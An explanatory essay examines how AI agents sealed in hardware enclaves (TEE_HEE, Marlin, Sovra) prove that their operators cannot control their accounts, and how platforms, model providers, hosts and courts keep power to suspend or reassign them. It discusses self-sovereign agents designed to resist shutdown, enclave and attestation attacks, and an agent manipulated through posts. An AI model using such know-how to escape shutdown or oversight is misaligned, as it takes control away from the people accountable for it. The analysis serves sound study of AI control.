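# Platform suspension and account recovery as a distributed off-switch for autonomous AI agents

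## Agents, accounts and sealed hardware

An autonomous AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps and chooses each step itself. Such agents already trade, run social media accounts and hold cryptocurrency. A few developers have put an agent inside sealed hardware that locks out even them, so that strangers can check that nobody is steering it. The agent still depends on companies for services such as a social media account or access to a model. Those companies can cut it off or, in some cases, give its account to someone else.

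### What an agent is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as an AI model that "directs its own processes and tool use". Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a human. Anthropic lists four components, each of which somebody can oversee: the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. To work out who can stop or take over an agent, it is more useful to divide it slightly differently, into model, program loop, memory, accounts and money, because different people hold these parts.

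Most agents send text over the internet to a model provider and pay for each reply, rather than running their own copy of a model. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) point out in *Trustless Autonomy* that this gives the provider a kill switch, since banning the account or withdrawing the service halts the agent at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce that control.

The program loop is ordinary software that sends the model a description of the situation, reads the reply and carries out the action. The operator (the person or organisation that builds, launches or pays for the agent) normally writes the loop and can rewrite it at any time. The memory is usually a database of past events. Because the model stays fixed, whatever the agent learns from experience is stored in that database, and anyone who can edit the database can change how the agent behaves.

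The operator has usually opened the agent's accounts and knows the passwords. The agent's money is in the operator's bank account or in a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the operator also has, so the operator can usually reach nearly everything. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, a post by an AI company about an agent it helped to build, points out that a developer can therefore post in the agent's name, or delete its posts, without any follower being able to tell.

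### An entry in a database and a key

A platform is a company or community that runs a service on which people or agents hold accounts. It stores each account as an entry in its own database. The right password lets someone log in, but the platform controls the entry and can edit, block or reassign it regardless of the password.

X, formerly Twitter, argued in court in 2024 that it owns the accounts on its service. CNN (2024) reported that the satirical site The Onion had won a bankruptcy auction for Infowars, the outlet of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and that the sale included its social media accounts. X did not object to the sale of the company, only to the transfer of Infowars' X accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Flexes Muscle to Stop Infowars’ X Account Sale to The Onion* quotes its position that "X Corp. owns the X Accounts", with users holding only a licence. This was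 X's legal argument, not a ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman thought the claim unremarkable, since many platforms have such terms, but found it unusual that X enforced them in public. CNN also reported that X had earlier seized the handle @America for a political committee of its owner, Elon Musk. For an agent, legal title matters less than the company's ability to change the account entry.

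A blockchain wallet works differently. A blockchain is a public record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it and agree on what to add. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of where the two fields meet, compares it to a bulletin board to which people can only add. On the Ethereum blockchain, an account is an address with a balance. According to the guide *Ethereum accounts*, software picks a random private key, 64 characters long, and uses it to compute a public key and then the address. Nobody can work back from the address to the private key. To send money, the holder signs a transaction with the private key, and the network can check the signature without seeing the key. The money always stays on the shared record, and whoever has the private key can move it.

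A wallet is the app a person uses to operate such an account, but in writing about agents, "its own wallet" usually means that the agent holds the private key.

Ethereum's introduction for newcomers, *Holding the keys to your digital future*, warns of the drawbacks of this arrangement: there is no customer support, transactions are final, and a lost wallet can be recovered only with a list of words the user wrote down at the start. Cryptocurrency exchanges do offer an ordinary password reset, which is possible because the exchange holds the funds and the customer again has only an entry in a database.

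An agent has more control over a wallet than over a social media account, though a wallet address and a username look much alike from outside. If only the agent knows the wallet's private key, only the agent can spend the money. If only the agent knows the account's password, the platform can still lock it out or give someone else access.

### Suspension, revocation and recovery

Suspension temporarily or permanently prevents anyone from acting through an account or credential. In the milder form described on X's help page, the company may stop a user from posting for a set period after reports of spam or abuse, and users who think their suspension is a mistake can appeal. According to Microsoft's *Account suspension*, an owner whose account is permanently suspended also forfeits licences, subscriptions and any balance in the account.

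Revocation cancels a single credential but leaves the account in place. A credential shows a service that a request comes from the right party. For a person it may be a password, and for a program it is often a token, a long string of characters sent with each request. NIST, the US standards institute, defines revocation in its digital identity guidelines as removing the binding between the credential and the account. Programmers sometimes publish a file on GitHub, a site for storing code, with a token accidentally left in it. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* explains that the site cancels such a token automatically and that nobody can restore it, so the owner has to make a new one. Anyone who finds a leaked token can also report it, and GitHub will cancel it without asking who they are. This risks cancelling a good token by mistake, but in NIST's judgement, leaving a compromised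 credential active usually does more damage.

Recovery gives control of an account to a person who does not have its current password or key. Typically, someone who has lost a phone gets back in with a code they printed earlier. NIST also allows a service to send a code to a trusted friend whom the user named in advance, or to check the user's identity again. The person can then add new credentials.

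These procedures assume a rightful owner who has lost the means to log in and whom the service can recognise. That assumption does not hold for an agent in sealed hardware, because the person who presents a passport is not the party that has been running the account. Recovering the account also lets a person act in the agent's name, for example by posting as the agent, whereas suspension and revocation can only stop it.

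### Enclaves and remote attestation

On an ordinary computer, whoever runs the machine can see and change what its programs do. So can the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that lets one machine host several virtual ones. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area where a program runs without any of them being able to read or alter it. The processor keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and blocks all access from outside. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on how to identify agents, counts even the hardware's owner among those shut out.

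Most mobile phones already contain an enclave, which guards data such as the face data that unlocks the phone, and Allen and colleagues list server processors from Intel and AMD and AI chips from Nvidia that offer the same protection. Enclaves no longer slow computation much. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown on Nvidia's hardware at under 7 percent for a small language model and close to zero for larger ones.

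Neither outsiders nor the owner can look inside an enclave, so outsiders use remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware, to check which program it contains. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure. The outsider sends a challenge, typically a number never used before. The hardware computes a hash of the program and settings with which the enclave started. This hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware puts the hash and the number into a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The outsider can then check that the signature is genuine, that the number is the one just sent (otherwise somebody could replay an old report) and that the hash matches the expected program. If the operator has published the source code, anyone can build the program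 and compare its hash with the one in the report.

A matching fingerprint identifies the program. It does not show that the program is well written or that the agent will behave sensibly. The seal has weak points as well, and Allen and colleagues are frank about them:

- Enclaves defend against hostile software, not against a person with tools and access to the machine. An attack called TEE.Fail reads secrets by tapping the connection to the memory chips, so users also have to trust the cloud company to guard its buildings.
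- Nothing in the design stops a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to sign false attestations.
- Plain mistakes happen. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations with software alone.

An enclave protects a program from spying and tampering, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will keep running. Anyone who controls the power supply can still switch the program off. The builders of TEE_HEE, the agent in the Nous Research post, acknowledged that they could shut down the one machine that ran it.

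A program can generate a private key inside an enclave and never send it out, and attestation lets outsiders confirm that the enclave is running that program. This gives them good evidence that only the program can spend the money the key controls. Passwords are harder to secure this way because the platform has its own ways into the account. An agent has operator independence if its operator cannot direct it, change it or act through its accounts, and that independence is verifiable if outsiders can check it.

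### Two meanings of autonomy

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often say that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Allen and colleagues call this a misconception because the word has two meanings. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and experience instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A smart contract, which is a program that the computers of a blockchain run jointly, can have a great deal of execution autonomy while only following fixed rules. Current AI agents decide a lot for themselves, but an administrator can shut down the server they run on. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It automates payments by letting the agent pay without a human approving each one, which conventional financial systems can also do.

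Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy, under which a higher power may still step in, from sovereignty, under which no higher power can override the agent's decisions.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of an agent with both kinds of autonomy. It defines a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means the agent can do its tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep itself going without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools as conditions change.

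Under the definition, operational independence is weaker than operator independence, because an agent may work for months without supervision while its operator keeps every password. Persistence means that no single actor can easily shut the agent down, but it leaves open what several actors could do together. Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree, and in April 2026 they wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist.

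### An imagined fund agent

Suppose a small company writes an agent that manages other people's savings. It publishes the code and runs the program in an enclave on a rented cloud server. Depositors send cryptocurrency to the agent's wallet, whose private key exists only inside the enclave. The agent invests the money, pays it back on request and keeps a small fee. It posts its trades and answers questions from a social network account whose password it generated itself. It also pays a provider in cryptocurrency for access to the model it uses for reasoning. Qu and colleagues note that some such services already accept cryptocurrency.

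The company can no longer read the key, alter the program or log in to the social media account, and depositors can check the attestation to see which program holds their money. The attestation does not cover the model, which runs on the provider's machines, so the agent has to trust the provider's replies. The agent also lacks persistence, because it cannot copy itself elsewhere. The social network, the model provider and the cloud company are each a chokepoint, because each can withhold a service that the agent needs. The social network can also give the agent's account to somebody else, but none of the three can move the money in the wallet.

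Some people see these scattered powers as a distributed off-switch and a valuable check on an agent that nobody else can stop. Others think the same powers weaken the agent's provable independence from its operator.

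## How an agent proves that its operator cannot control its accounts

In October 2024, Nous Research and Teleport, a team at the Ethereum research company Flashbots, released an agent named TEE_HEE on X. They wanted to prove to strangers that they could no longer post in its name. They published their method, so outsiders can check the proof and see what it doesn't show.

### The hidden human

Truth Terminal, then a popular AI account on X, relied on its operators to paste the model's replies into the site. Followers could not check whether the operators did this faithfully. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man inside. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because nobody can prove that they have forgotten something.

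Operators also have a motive to cheat. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise a cryptocurrency token.

Outsiders can look for signs of human control in an account's behaviour, but the results are rough. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied two detection methods to the same 10,659 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One method flagged 8.8 percent as possibly human-controlled, and the other flagged 20.1 percent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a 44-hour shutdown of the site as a test. Agents on an automatic schedule resumed posting before human operators came back, so the share of posts that looked autonomous rose just after the restart. Such methods can estimate how common human control is across many accounts,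 but they can't show that a particular account is free of it, and an operator who knows the test can post on a schedule.

### Taking over the account

TEE_HEE ran on an Intel processor with TDX, a technology that turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The machine had no remote login for administrators. The agent's Ethereum wallet was the easy part, since only the enclave ever had its private key. The X account was harder because people had opened it and knew its password. Nous Research describes the handover in these steps:

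1. The builders gave the program the passwords to an X account and to an email account at Cock.li, an email service that lets users do without recovery options.
2. The program, which operated a web browser from inside the enclave, checked that the email account had no recovery options. It then generated a new email password and set it.
3. It logged in to X, set a new password there too, and made the Cock.li address the account's linked email.
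4. It deleted any linked phone number, disconnected all outside apps and ended every open session.
5. It approved an access token for itself, with permission to read, post and send direct messages.

The email account has to come first because whoever controls it can ask X to reset the password. Apps and open sessions matter because they let someone post without knowing the password. With the token, the program didn't have to click through X's website, which X's systems might have flagged as suspicious. From then on, TEE_HEE posted every thirty minutes.

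### Reading the attestation

Immediately after changing the X password, the program requested an attestation from the processor, a signed report that Intel calls a quote. Nous Research lists four important fields in the quote: a measurement of the software, a field that the program fills in itself, the state of the hardware and its firmware, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel's key. TEE_HEE wrote its X username into the second field.

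X signs nothing in this procedure, and the processor cannot check who controls an X account. The quote shows only that a certain program put a certain username in the field. The builders' claim follows if the program writes the username only after it has taken over the account, so a sceptic has to read the code to check that it does.

The sceptic also has to confirm that this code is what ran. Nous Research describes the measurement as one hash of the entire virtual machine, but TDX spreads it over several values. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), the field called MRTD covers only the firmware that starts the machine. Four registers record what loads afterwards. Software can add an entry to a register but cannot erase one, because the processor computes each new value from the old one:

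new value = SHA-384(old value followed by the new entry)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. The final value depends on every entry and their order, so anyone with the list of entries can recompute it and compare.

*TEE Meme Coin Community*, a post by Phala, whose Dstack software loaded TEE_HEE into its enclave, describes the check. The sceptic verifies Intel's signature, runs the published operating system image to see whether it gives the same measurements, and searches the image for back doors. The sceptic then examines the last register, which for TEE_HEE had three entries. One was the hash of a configuration file that names the agent's program, which the sceptic can then download and inspect.

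The configuration file also contained secret access keys, so the builders could not publish it. Phala instead produced a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the file has the attested hash and names the right program without revealing the rest of its contents. Those hidden contents include startup settings that might change how the program behaves. Phala also admitted that nobody could yet rebuild the operating system image exactly from its source code, so outsiders could inspect the finished image but could not fully confirm where it came from. In the attestation quote that Phala prints, two of the registers meant to describe the operating system contain only zeros, and the post does not explain why.

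A quote that passes is easy to overinterpret. An hour and a half after TEE_HEE first ran, somebody created a cryptocurrency token named $TEE, whose notional value soon reached $45 million. Phala wrote that the attestation made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The attestation can show that the agent's program doesn't issue tokens, but not what the builders or anyone else did from another wallet.

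### What the proof leaves to trust

If every check succeeds, the sceptic knows that a genuine Intel processor ran a known program, and that this program set the passwords of the named X account and its email account without revealing them. While the program runs unaltered, its builders cannot log in, at least until it releases the passwords to them after seven days, as they designed it to do.

A saved attestation quote is evidence about a single moment, so it does not show that the enclave is still running or still has the account. Nothing in an ordinary post shows that the agent wrote it, either. Nous Research mentions that the agent could sign each post with its private key and readers could ignore unsigned ones. This would let readers detect forged posts, but it would not show them when a post had been deleted. 0G, a later test network for AI agents, signs every response in this way.

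Several parties outside the enclave also kept some power over TEE_HEE, including X, Cock.li, Intel, whoever ran the machine, and OpenRouter, a service that passes an agent's requests on to model providers. The table assumes that the enclave works as designed.

| Party | Stop the agent? | Read its data? | Alter what it does? | Impersonate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes, on X, by suspending the account or cancelling the token | Posts and direct messages | Can delete posts, but cannot change the program | Yes, on X, because it controls the account entry |
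| Cock.li (email host) | Indirectly, by using a password reset to take the X account | Email | No | Yes, on X, after a password reset |
| OpenRouter (model router) | Yes, by refusing requests | Every request and reply | Yes, by changing the model or its replies | In effect, because the program posts the text it receives |
| Intel (chip maker) | Not directly | No | No | Could vouch for a false enclave, but has no password to the account |
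| Whoever runs the machine | Yes, by cutting the power or the network | No | Can delay or block messages, but cannot change the program | No |

None of the five could spend the money in the wallet by these means.

Nous Research chose an email account without recovery options to keep the builders out, but the email host's administrators could still read a reset message from X. X itself has even more power, and people disagree about whether this defeats the proof. Nous Research suggests that platforms, too, could run part of their login systems in enclaves, so that outsiders could check how they work.

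OpenRouter poses the biggest problem for a claim that TEE_HEE was autonomous, because a dishonest router could have written all of the agent's posts while the attestation stayed valid. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted the router not to do this. A later project from the Flashbots community, *TEE.CEO*, ran a model for its private conversations inside an enclave on an Nvidia chip, which removes the router. The developer must be able to run the model, so this doesn't work for an agent that depends on a company's closed model.

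### Marlin's encumbered account

Marlin, a company that rents out enclaves, built a similar handover as a reusable service. Its *X Account encumbrance with Twitter Agent Service* defines an account as "encumbered" when its original user can no longer access or recover it and the service alone controls it. Marlin used the email provider Tuta, where an account can be recovered only with a phrase that the user can regenerate. The service uses an AI agent to click through the handover. It regenerates the phrase, which makes any copy the user kept useless, then changes the email and X passwords and replaces the X account's access tokens.

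Unlike TEE_HEE, Marlin's service creates its password by hashing secret data from a key management system. The system returns the same data after every restart, so the service can regain access to its account without storing anything. This makes the account more durable, but outsiders must also trust the key management system.

Marlin also lets anyone query the enclave, which returns four assurances: only the enclave knows the two passwords, the email account has no backup address, the developer page lists a single app, and the service has regenerated the tokens. The assurances don't cover phone numbers or open sessions, both of which TEE_HEE explicitly removed. They also come from the service itself, so they are useful only to someone who has verified the enclave's attestation and read the code.

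In Marlin's demonstration, anyone could pay 0.0001 ether to a smart contract and supply a text, which the enclave then posted. No AI decided what to post. Encumbrance proves who cannot use an account, and it works the same way whether the account is controlled by an agent that makes its own decisions or by a fixed rule.

### VET: authenticating each output

Verifiable Execution Traces (VET), a framework by Grigor and colleagues, authenticates an agent's outputs instead of relying on its passwords. It treats the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's program, as an adversary who may swap the model or invent replies. Each agent has an Agent Identity Document that lists its model and tools and how to verify the output of each. A hash of this document serves as the agent's identity. An output counts as authentic if it comes with a valid proof for every step that produced it, so its security depends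 on the weakest of those proofs.

For agents that call a model over the internet, Grigor and colleagues favour a method they call Web Proofs. A third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection between the host and the model provider. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the host sees the text. The notary then signs a commitment to the conversation, after which the host can no longer make up a reply. The model provider needs no changes, but the host must adapt its software to make each connection jointly with the notary.

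The proofs take time. In tests with five models, the first notarised reply took 15 to 80 percent longer than an ordinary one. By the thirty-second message of a conversation, replies took roughly two to eight times as long, because the host sends the whole history each time. This delay is tolerable for an agent that makes a few large decisions. VeriTrade, Grigor and colleagues' demonstration trading agent, needed 5.8 seconds per authenticated decision. A purely mathematical proof that a model computed its answer correctly is far slower, taking about 15 seconds for a tiny network with 61,000 parameters.

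VET would have detected a host that rewrote OpenRouter's replies to TEE_HEE, but not tampering by OpenRouter itself, because the framework assumes that outside services behave as specified. The host can also still choose what the public sees. If it dislikes the agent's decision, it can ask again and publish only the answer it prefers, with a valid proof. It can withhold an output or present an old one as new. Grigor and colleagues therefore distinguish host-independent authentication, which they achieve, from host-independent autonomy, an aspiration under which the host could not covertly influence the agent's decisions either.

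TEE_HEE's proof shows that the operator has lost control of the account, but it provides little evidence about any particular post. VET ties each output to a declared agent, though the operator may still hold every password. Operator independence therefore requires the kind of proof TEE_HEE provides, and an agent that trades other people's money would benefit from having both.

### Agents since TEE_HEE

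Later projects have made enclave agents easier to build, but not always more independent. Sovra, an AI cartoonist launched in February 2026, sells drawings at auction and posts them on X. According to EigenCloud's *Sovra* (2026), the agent holds its own X credentials inside an enclave and needs no human proxy. But the post's roadmap includes encumbering the X account, adding time delays to upgrades and renouncing ownership. Holding a password in an enclave does not prove that nobody else has it, and a developer who can still upgrade the program can direct the agent through a new version.

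The company then turned Sovra's design into a toolkit, AgentKit, which sets up agents with X or Substack accounts. EigenCloud's *Building for the Agentic Era* states that developers can define who may upgrade the agent and under what circumstances. Eigen Labs' *AgentKit Terms* (2026) are more careful than the marketing, and state that verification covers only the packaged code, not the "Soul Files" that configure the agent's character or anything the model writes. All requests to a model must also pass through the company's own gateway, which puts Eigen Labs in the position that OpenRouter had with TEE_HEE. A badge that calls such an agent "verified" may mislead people about the agent even though it is accurate about the code.

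### How far the enclave itself can be trusted

Everything so far assumes a sound enclave, and research in 2025 and 2026 has weakened that assumption. The most serious attacks involve physical access. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract a signing key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign attestations for programs that were not running in an enclave. They report that this breaks the guarantees of every application that relies on Dstack, the software TEE_HEE used. Intel has indicated that it cannot repair current processors with an update. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*. With about $159 of parts and one brief visit to the server, they could read a protected virtual machine and make a rogue one pass as trusted. According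 to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD say they do not promise to prevent attacks of this kind.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host take over a protected machine completely. Intel has fixed all five. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a malicious host could read memory protected by AMD's rival technology and forge attestations without touching the hardware. AMD issued firmware updates. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* reported two more attacks on AMD's system. Since flaws like these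 keep turning up, a quote's reliability depends on the firmware version it names, and a sceptic has to check that version against the latest fixes.

The people who check an attestation can also make mistakes. In June 2026 a thief used a genuine attestation to take about $1.7 million from Taiko, a network built on top of Ethereum. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains that the enclave ran the approved program but in debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. Taiko's contract did not check that setting, and a signing key that should have been secret was on GitHub. The chip's signature was real and the program's hash matched, so a depositor who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

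Another gap is that attestation may not show which machine a user is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research at TU Dresden in which a user verified a genuine enclave but was connected to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem matters less for an agent that people meet on X than for one to which they send confidential data directly.

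Attestation also doesn't show who has physical possession of the machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that this is the missing layer, since an attestation quote from a guarded data centre can look exactly like one from somebody's basement. This gap is especially bad for operator independence because the operator may have the most reason to break into the enclave. TEE_HEE's builders could unplug its machine, and the attestation did not rule out that they could also open the case.

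Two remedies are under way. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, though Intel had not yet released the tools when the post appeared. In the Proof of Cloud project, human witnesses confirm that a machine is where its provider claims. Both identify a company that guards the hardware against the operator. An agent in a large data centre therefore has better evidence of independence from its operator than one on a machine in the operator's office, but that evidence depends on trusting a cloud company that can also switch the agent off.

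## Whether suspension and recovery undercut the proof

TEE_HEE's builders could show that they no longer had its password, but X could still suspend the account or give it to someone else. This exposes the proof to an objection:

1. People rely on a sealed agent because no human can interfere with it.
2. A platform can interfere with it, by suspending its account or giving the account to another person.
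3. The operator, or a government, can press or deceive the platform into doing so.
4. The proof therefore assures people of less than it seems to.

Platforms can clearly interfere. It is less certain that people really want an agent no human can touch, or that an operator could easily get a platform to act. Even if both are true, how strong the objection is depends on which power the platform uses.

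### What builders want from a sealed agent

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, most of them developers, founders and researchers in the blockchain industry. They recruited participants mostly through referrals from earlier interviewees, and also by emailing known developers. The interviews were audio calls of 60 to 90 minutes about why people had wanted such an agent, what had been difficult and what might go wrong. Hu and colleagues also transcribed ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes, and the others reviewed the result.

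Trust was the main motive, but the interviewees meant several things by it. A developer at a cloud company thought that AI systems would not trick people as humans do. Another developer said that people trust these agents with money because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no insider can suddenly sell a large holding and leave everyone else with the loss. A third asked how depositors could know that nobody had built a back door into an agent, and thought the only solution was an enclave with a proof of each decision. Some distrusted any system that a single company can edit.

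The belief that an AI won't trick people is the weakest of these. Hu and colleagues list errors, bias and deception among the known faults of language models, and an enclave doesn't correct them. *AI Identity* explains that an enclave will faithfully run an agent whose reasoning somebody has hijacked. One interviewee had seen this happen on Spore.fun, an experiment in which sealed agents issue tokens and breed successors. People flooded an agent's Twitter feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed that it owned the token. So people can interfere with any agent that reads what strangers write, whatever platforms do.

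The hopes about dumping and back doors are narrower and easier to meet, because they concern insiders. X cannot sell the agent's tokens or alter the program in the enclave, so a depositor who mainly fears that the operator will run off with the money has little to fear from X suspending an account. Some builders also did not claim complete independence. A manager at a finance company pointed out that agents interact on centralised platforms, so the agent as a whole isn't decentralised.

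Hu and colleagues interviewed builders, not customers, so the study doesn't show how depositors see the matter. They acknowledge that the sample was small and that referrals tend to bring in people with similar backgrounds. Many interviewees also worked for companies that sell this technology or depend on it.

Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma based on the interviews. Language models make mistakes, so somebody ought to be able to stop an agent, but the researchers argue that a kill switch preserves the central human control that sealing the agent was meant to remove. This argument is convincing if the operator has the switch, but less so if the switch follows a rule. On Spore.fun, for example, the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. No human makes that decision, although someone rich enough could push the price down on purpose. A switch that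 only stops an agent also does not let anyone trade or post in its name, so it restores only part of an ordinary operator's control.

### Silencing an agent and speaking as it

Someone who calls an agent independent could mean that the operator cannot speak as the agent, that the operator cannot silence it, or that nobody can do either. TEE_HEE's proof is only about who can speak as the agent, because its builders could still shut it down.

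When X suspends an account, nobody can post from it, including the operator. The statement "the operator cannot speak as the agent" therefore remains true, even if the operator persuaded X to suspend the account, because the suspension only silences the agent.

Recovery can make the statement false. If X resets the password and gives the account to the operator, the operator can then post as the agent, even though the enclave is intact and nobody has altered the program. If X gives the account to a third party, the operator is still locked out, but followers are still misled, because they attribute a human's posts to a program.

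Recovery is also harder to notice than suspension, because the account stays up and keeps its name, followers and history. The old attestation quote still passes its checks, and an impostor could cite it as evidence that no human is posting.

A wallet key can meet a much stricter standard of exclusive control. *Liquefaction* (2024), a paper on putting cryptographic keys under the control of programs, gives the example of a briber who rents somebody's key to cast that person's vote. The deal works only if the owner has no other way to use the key, since the owner could otherwise override the vote. An X account can't meet this standard, because X can always get into the account and give others access.

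An agent with a social media account depends on the platform's willingness to keep that account open, whereas a blockchain wallet has no custodian to depend on. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, misses this difference. It describes agents that have their own wallets and social accounts and that no human can stop, and it attributes this to the infrastructure rather than to "any custodian's forbearance".

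The gap would narrow if the agent signed every post with its wallet key, as Nous Research suggested. A person who recovered the account would get the name but could not produce the signatures. Recovery would then do little more than suspension does for readers who check the signatures, though most followers would probably never check.

### Tricking the platform

The objection assumes that an operator could get a platform to hand over an account. In 2026 strangers got Instagram to hand over thousands of other people's accounts. Instagram's owner, Meta, had introduced an AI support assistant for people who were locked out. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* reports that attackers asked it to link their own email address to somebody else's account and then reset the password. Security Boulevard's *Meta AI Support Data Breach Affects Over 20,000 Instagram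 Accounts* (2026) explains that the tool did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, and This Week in Security reports that the attackers could take over their accounts and read their direct messages.

One of the hijacked accounts had belonged to the Obama White House and had not posted since 2017. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that the account posted an AI-generated image with a political slogan, although Meta did not confirm how the hackers got in. Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone, protected users. Engadget's early article reported that the attackers got past it, while Security Boulevard reported that the hijacked accounts did not have it switched on.

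The case involved people's Instagram accounts rather than agents' X accounts, so it can't be used to estimate how often an operator would succeed. But the attackers had no real connection to the accounts they took, whereas an operator who opened an agent's account would have a far more convincing claim to it. A government may not need to convince the platform, since it can order a company within its jurisdiction to act.

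### The fund agent in trouble

Much depends on the details of the imagined fund agent's case. This example assumes that its account is on X and that the company opened it before the program took it over, as TEE_HEE's builders did.

If X suspends the account, as it did with ElizaOS, a maker of agent software, the fund keeps trading. Depositors lose the place where they asked questions, but they can still follow the wallet's transactions on the blockchain. The company cannot speak as the fund, so the claim of independence holds. But the suspension makes fraud easier, because anyone can open a similar account and announce that the fund has moved there, and the real agent cannot contradict them on X.

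Depositors fare worse if the company tells X that somebody has hacked the account and asks for it back. To X, a handover to an enclave looks just like a theft, because in both cases the password and linked email address change within minutes, the phone number disappears and every open session ends. The company can show that it opened the account, and it may still have the original email address. The agent has no identity documents, and it may never learn that X is considering the request. A conscientious support worker following the usual procedure might well return the account to the company.

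The company could have an honest reason to take the account back, such as expecting lawsuits over its agent's false statements. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees believed that their team remained legally responsible for whatever their agent did, because they controlled whether it kept running. Once the company has the account, it can post as the fund. The sealed key still prevents it from moving the money in the wallet, but it can announce a new deposit address, and people who trust the account will send money there, where the key doesn't protect it.

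A court could also order a transfer. Suppose the company goes bankrupt and the official who sells its assets asks for the account, much as the sale of Infowars included its social media accounts. If X complies, the official or the buyer can speak as the fund. Because the official now runs the company's affairs, the operator has in effect recovered the account. If the court instead gives the account to depositors whom the agent misled, the operator remains locked out and the narrow claim of independence is still true. In either case depositors would probably find out, because court orders, unlike support requests, are usually public.

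The same court would struggle to transfer the wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines a family with a death certificate, a will and a court order for a dead man's agent, and nobody to serve them on. The paper is design fiction about a made-up standard for inheriting agents, in which Hu and Fangting played both defenders and attackers with the help of language models. It is not evidence of what courts do, but it illustrates a real difficulty. In the story, once heirs can claim an agent by proving that its owner has died, attackers buy three false attestations and take the agents of a woman who is still alive. The defenders add more witnesses, waiting periods and a right to object, and each fix brings back an institution that the blockchain was supposed to make unnecessary. Any procedure that lets a rightful claimant take over an agent gives a forger something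 to imitate, and Meta's support tool failed in much the same way.

Suspension can be very costly even when the operator gains nothing from it. Suppose the fund holds $10 million in cryptocurrency and prices fall by 30 percent in a day. If X suspends the account that morning, the fund can still trade, but depositors who suddenly hear nothing may panic and withdraw, which forces it to sell at bad prices. If the model provider suspends the agent, the program cannot decide anything. Had it been about to sell half its holdings before the fall, it would have lost $1.5 million, but now it loses $3 million. (Had it been about to buy, the suspension would have saved money.)

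Whether depositors can withdraw their money in the meantime depends on the program. A fixed rule can pay withdrawals without the model, but if the model has to approve each one, depositors cannot withdraw. A suspension by the cloud host is worse because the key exists only inside the enclave. If the program never restarts and has stored no encrypted copy of the key, nobody can ever move the money. The company's claim of independence remains true even when depositors cannot get their money back.

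### Independence from whom?

Defenders of the proof can reply that an agent can be independent of its operator even if others can still interfere with it. A politician who puts shares into a blind trust cannot tell the trustee what to buy, and the trust is still genuine even though a court could freeze it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge in their definition of "trustlessness" that it often merely moves trust to code, hardware or governance. On this view, X is one more party to trust, alongside the chip maker and the cloud host.

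This answer works for suspension but not for recovery, which can put the operator back in the account. A promise by X never to return the account would be as hard to verify as a developer's promise to forget a password.

Suspension is a little more harmful to independence than the answer suggests, because the threat of it alone can change what an agent does. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that tracks its profits, failures and bans and revises its strategy in response. If X locked the fund agent out for a day whenever it criticised a certain company, the agent would learn to stop, and might no longer tell depositors why it sold that company's token. X would have changed the agent's conduct without touching its program. The attested hash would stay the same because the lesson is stored in the agent's memory, so depositors who check the hash would not notice the change.

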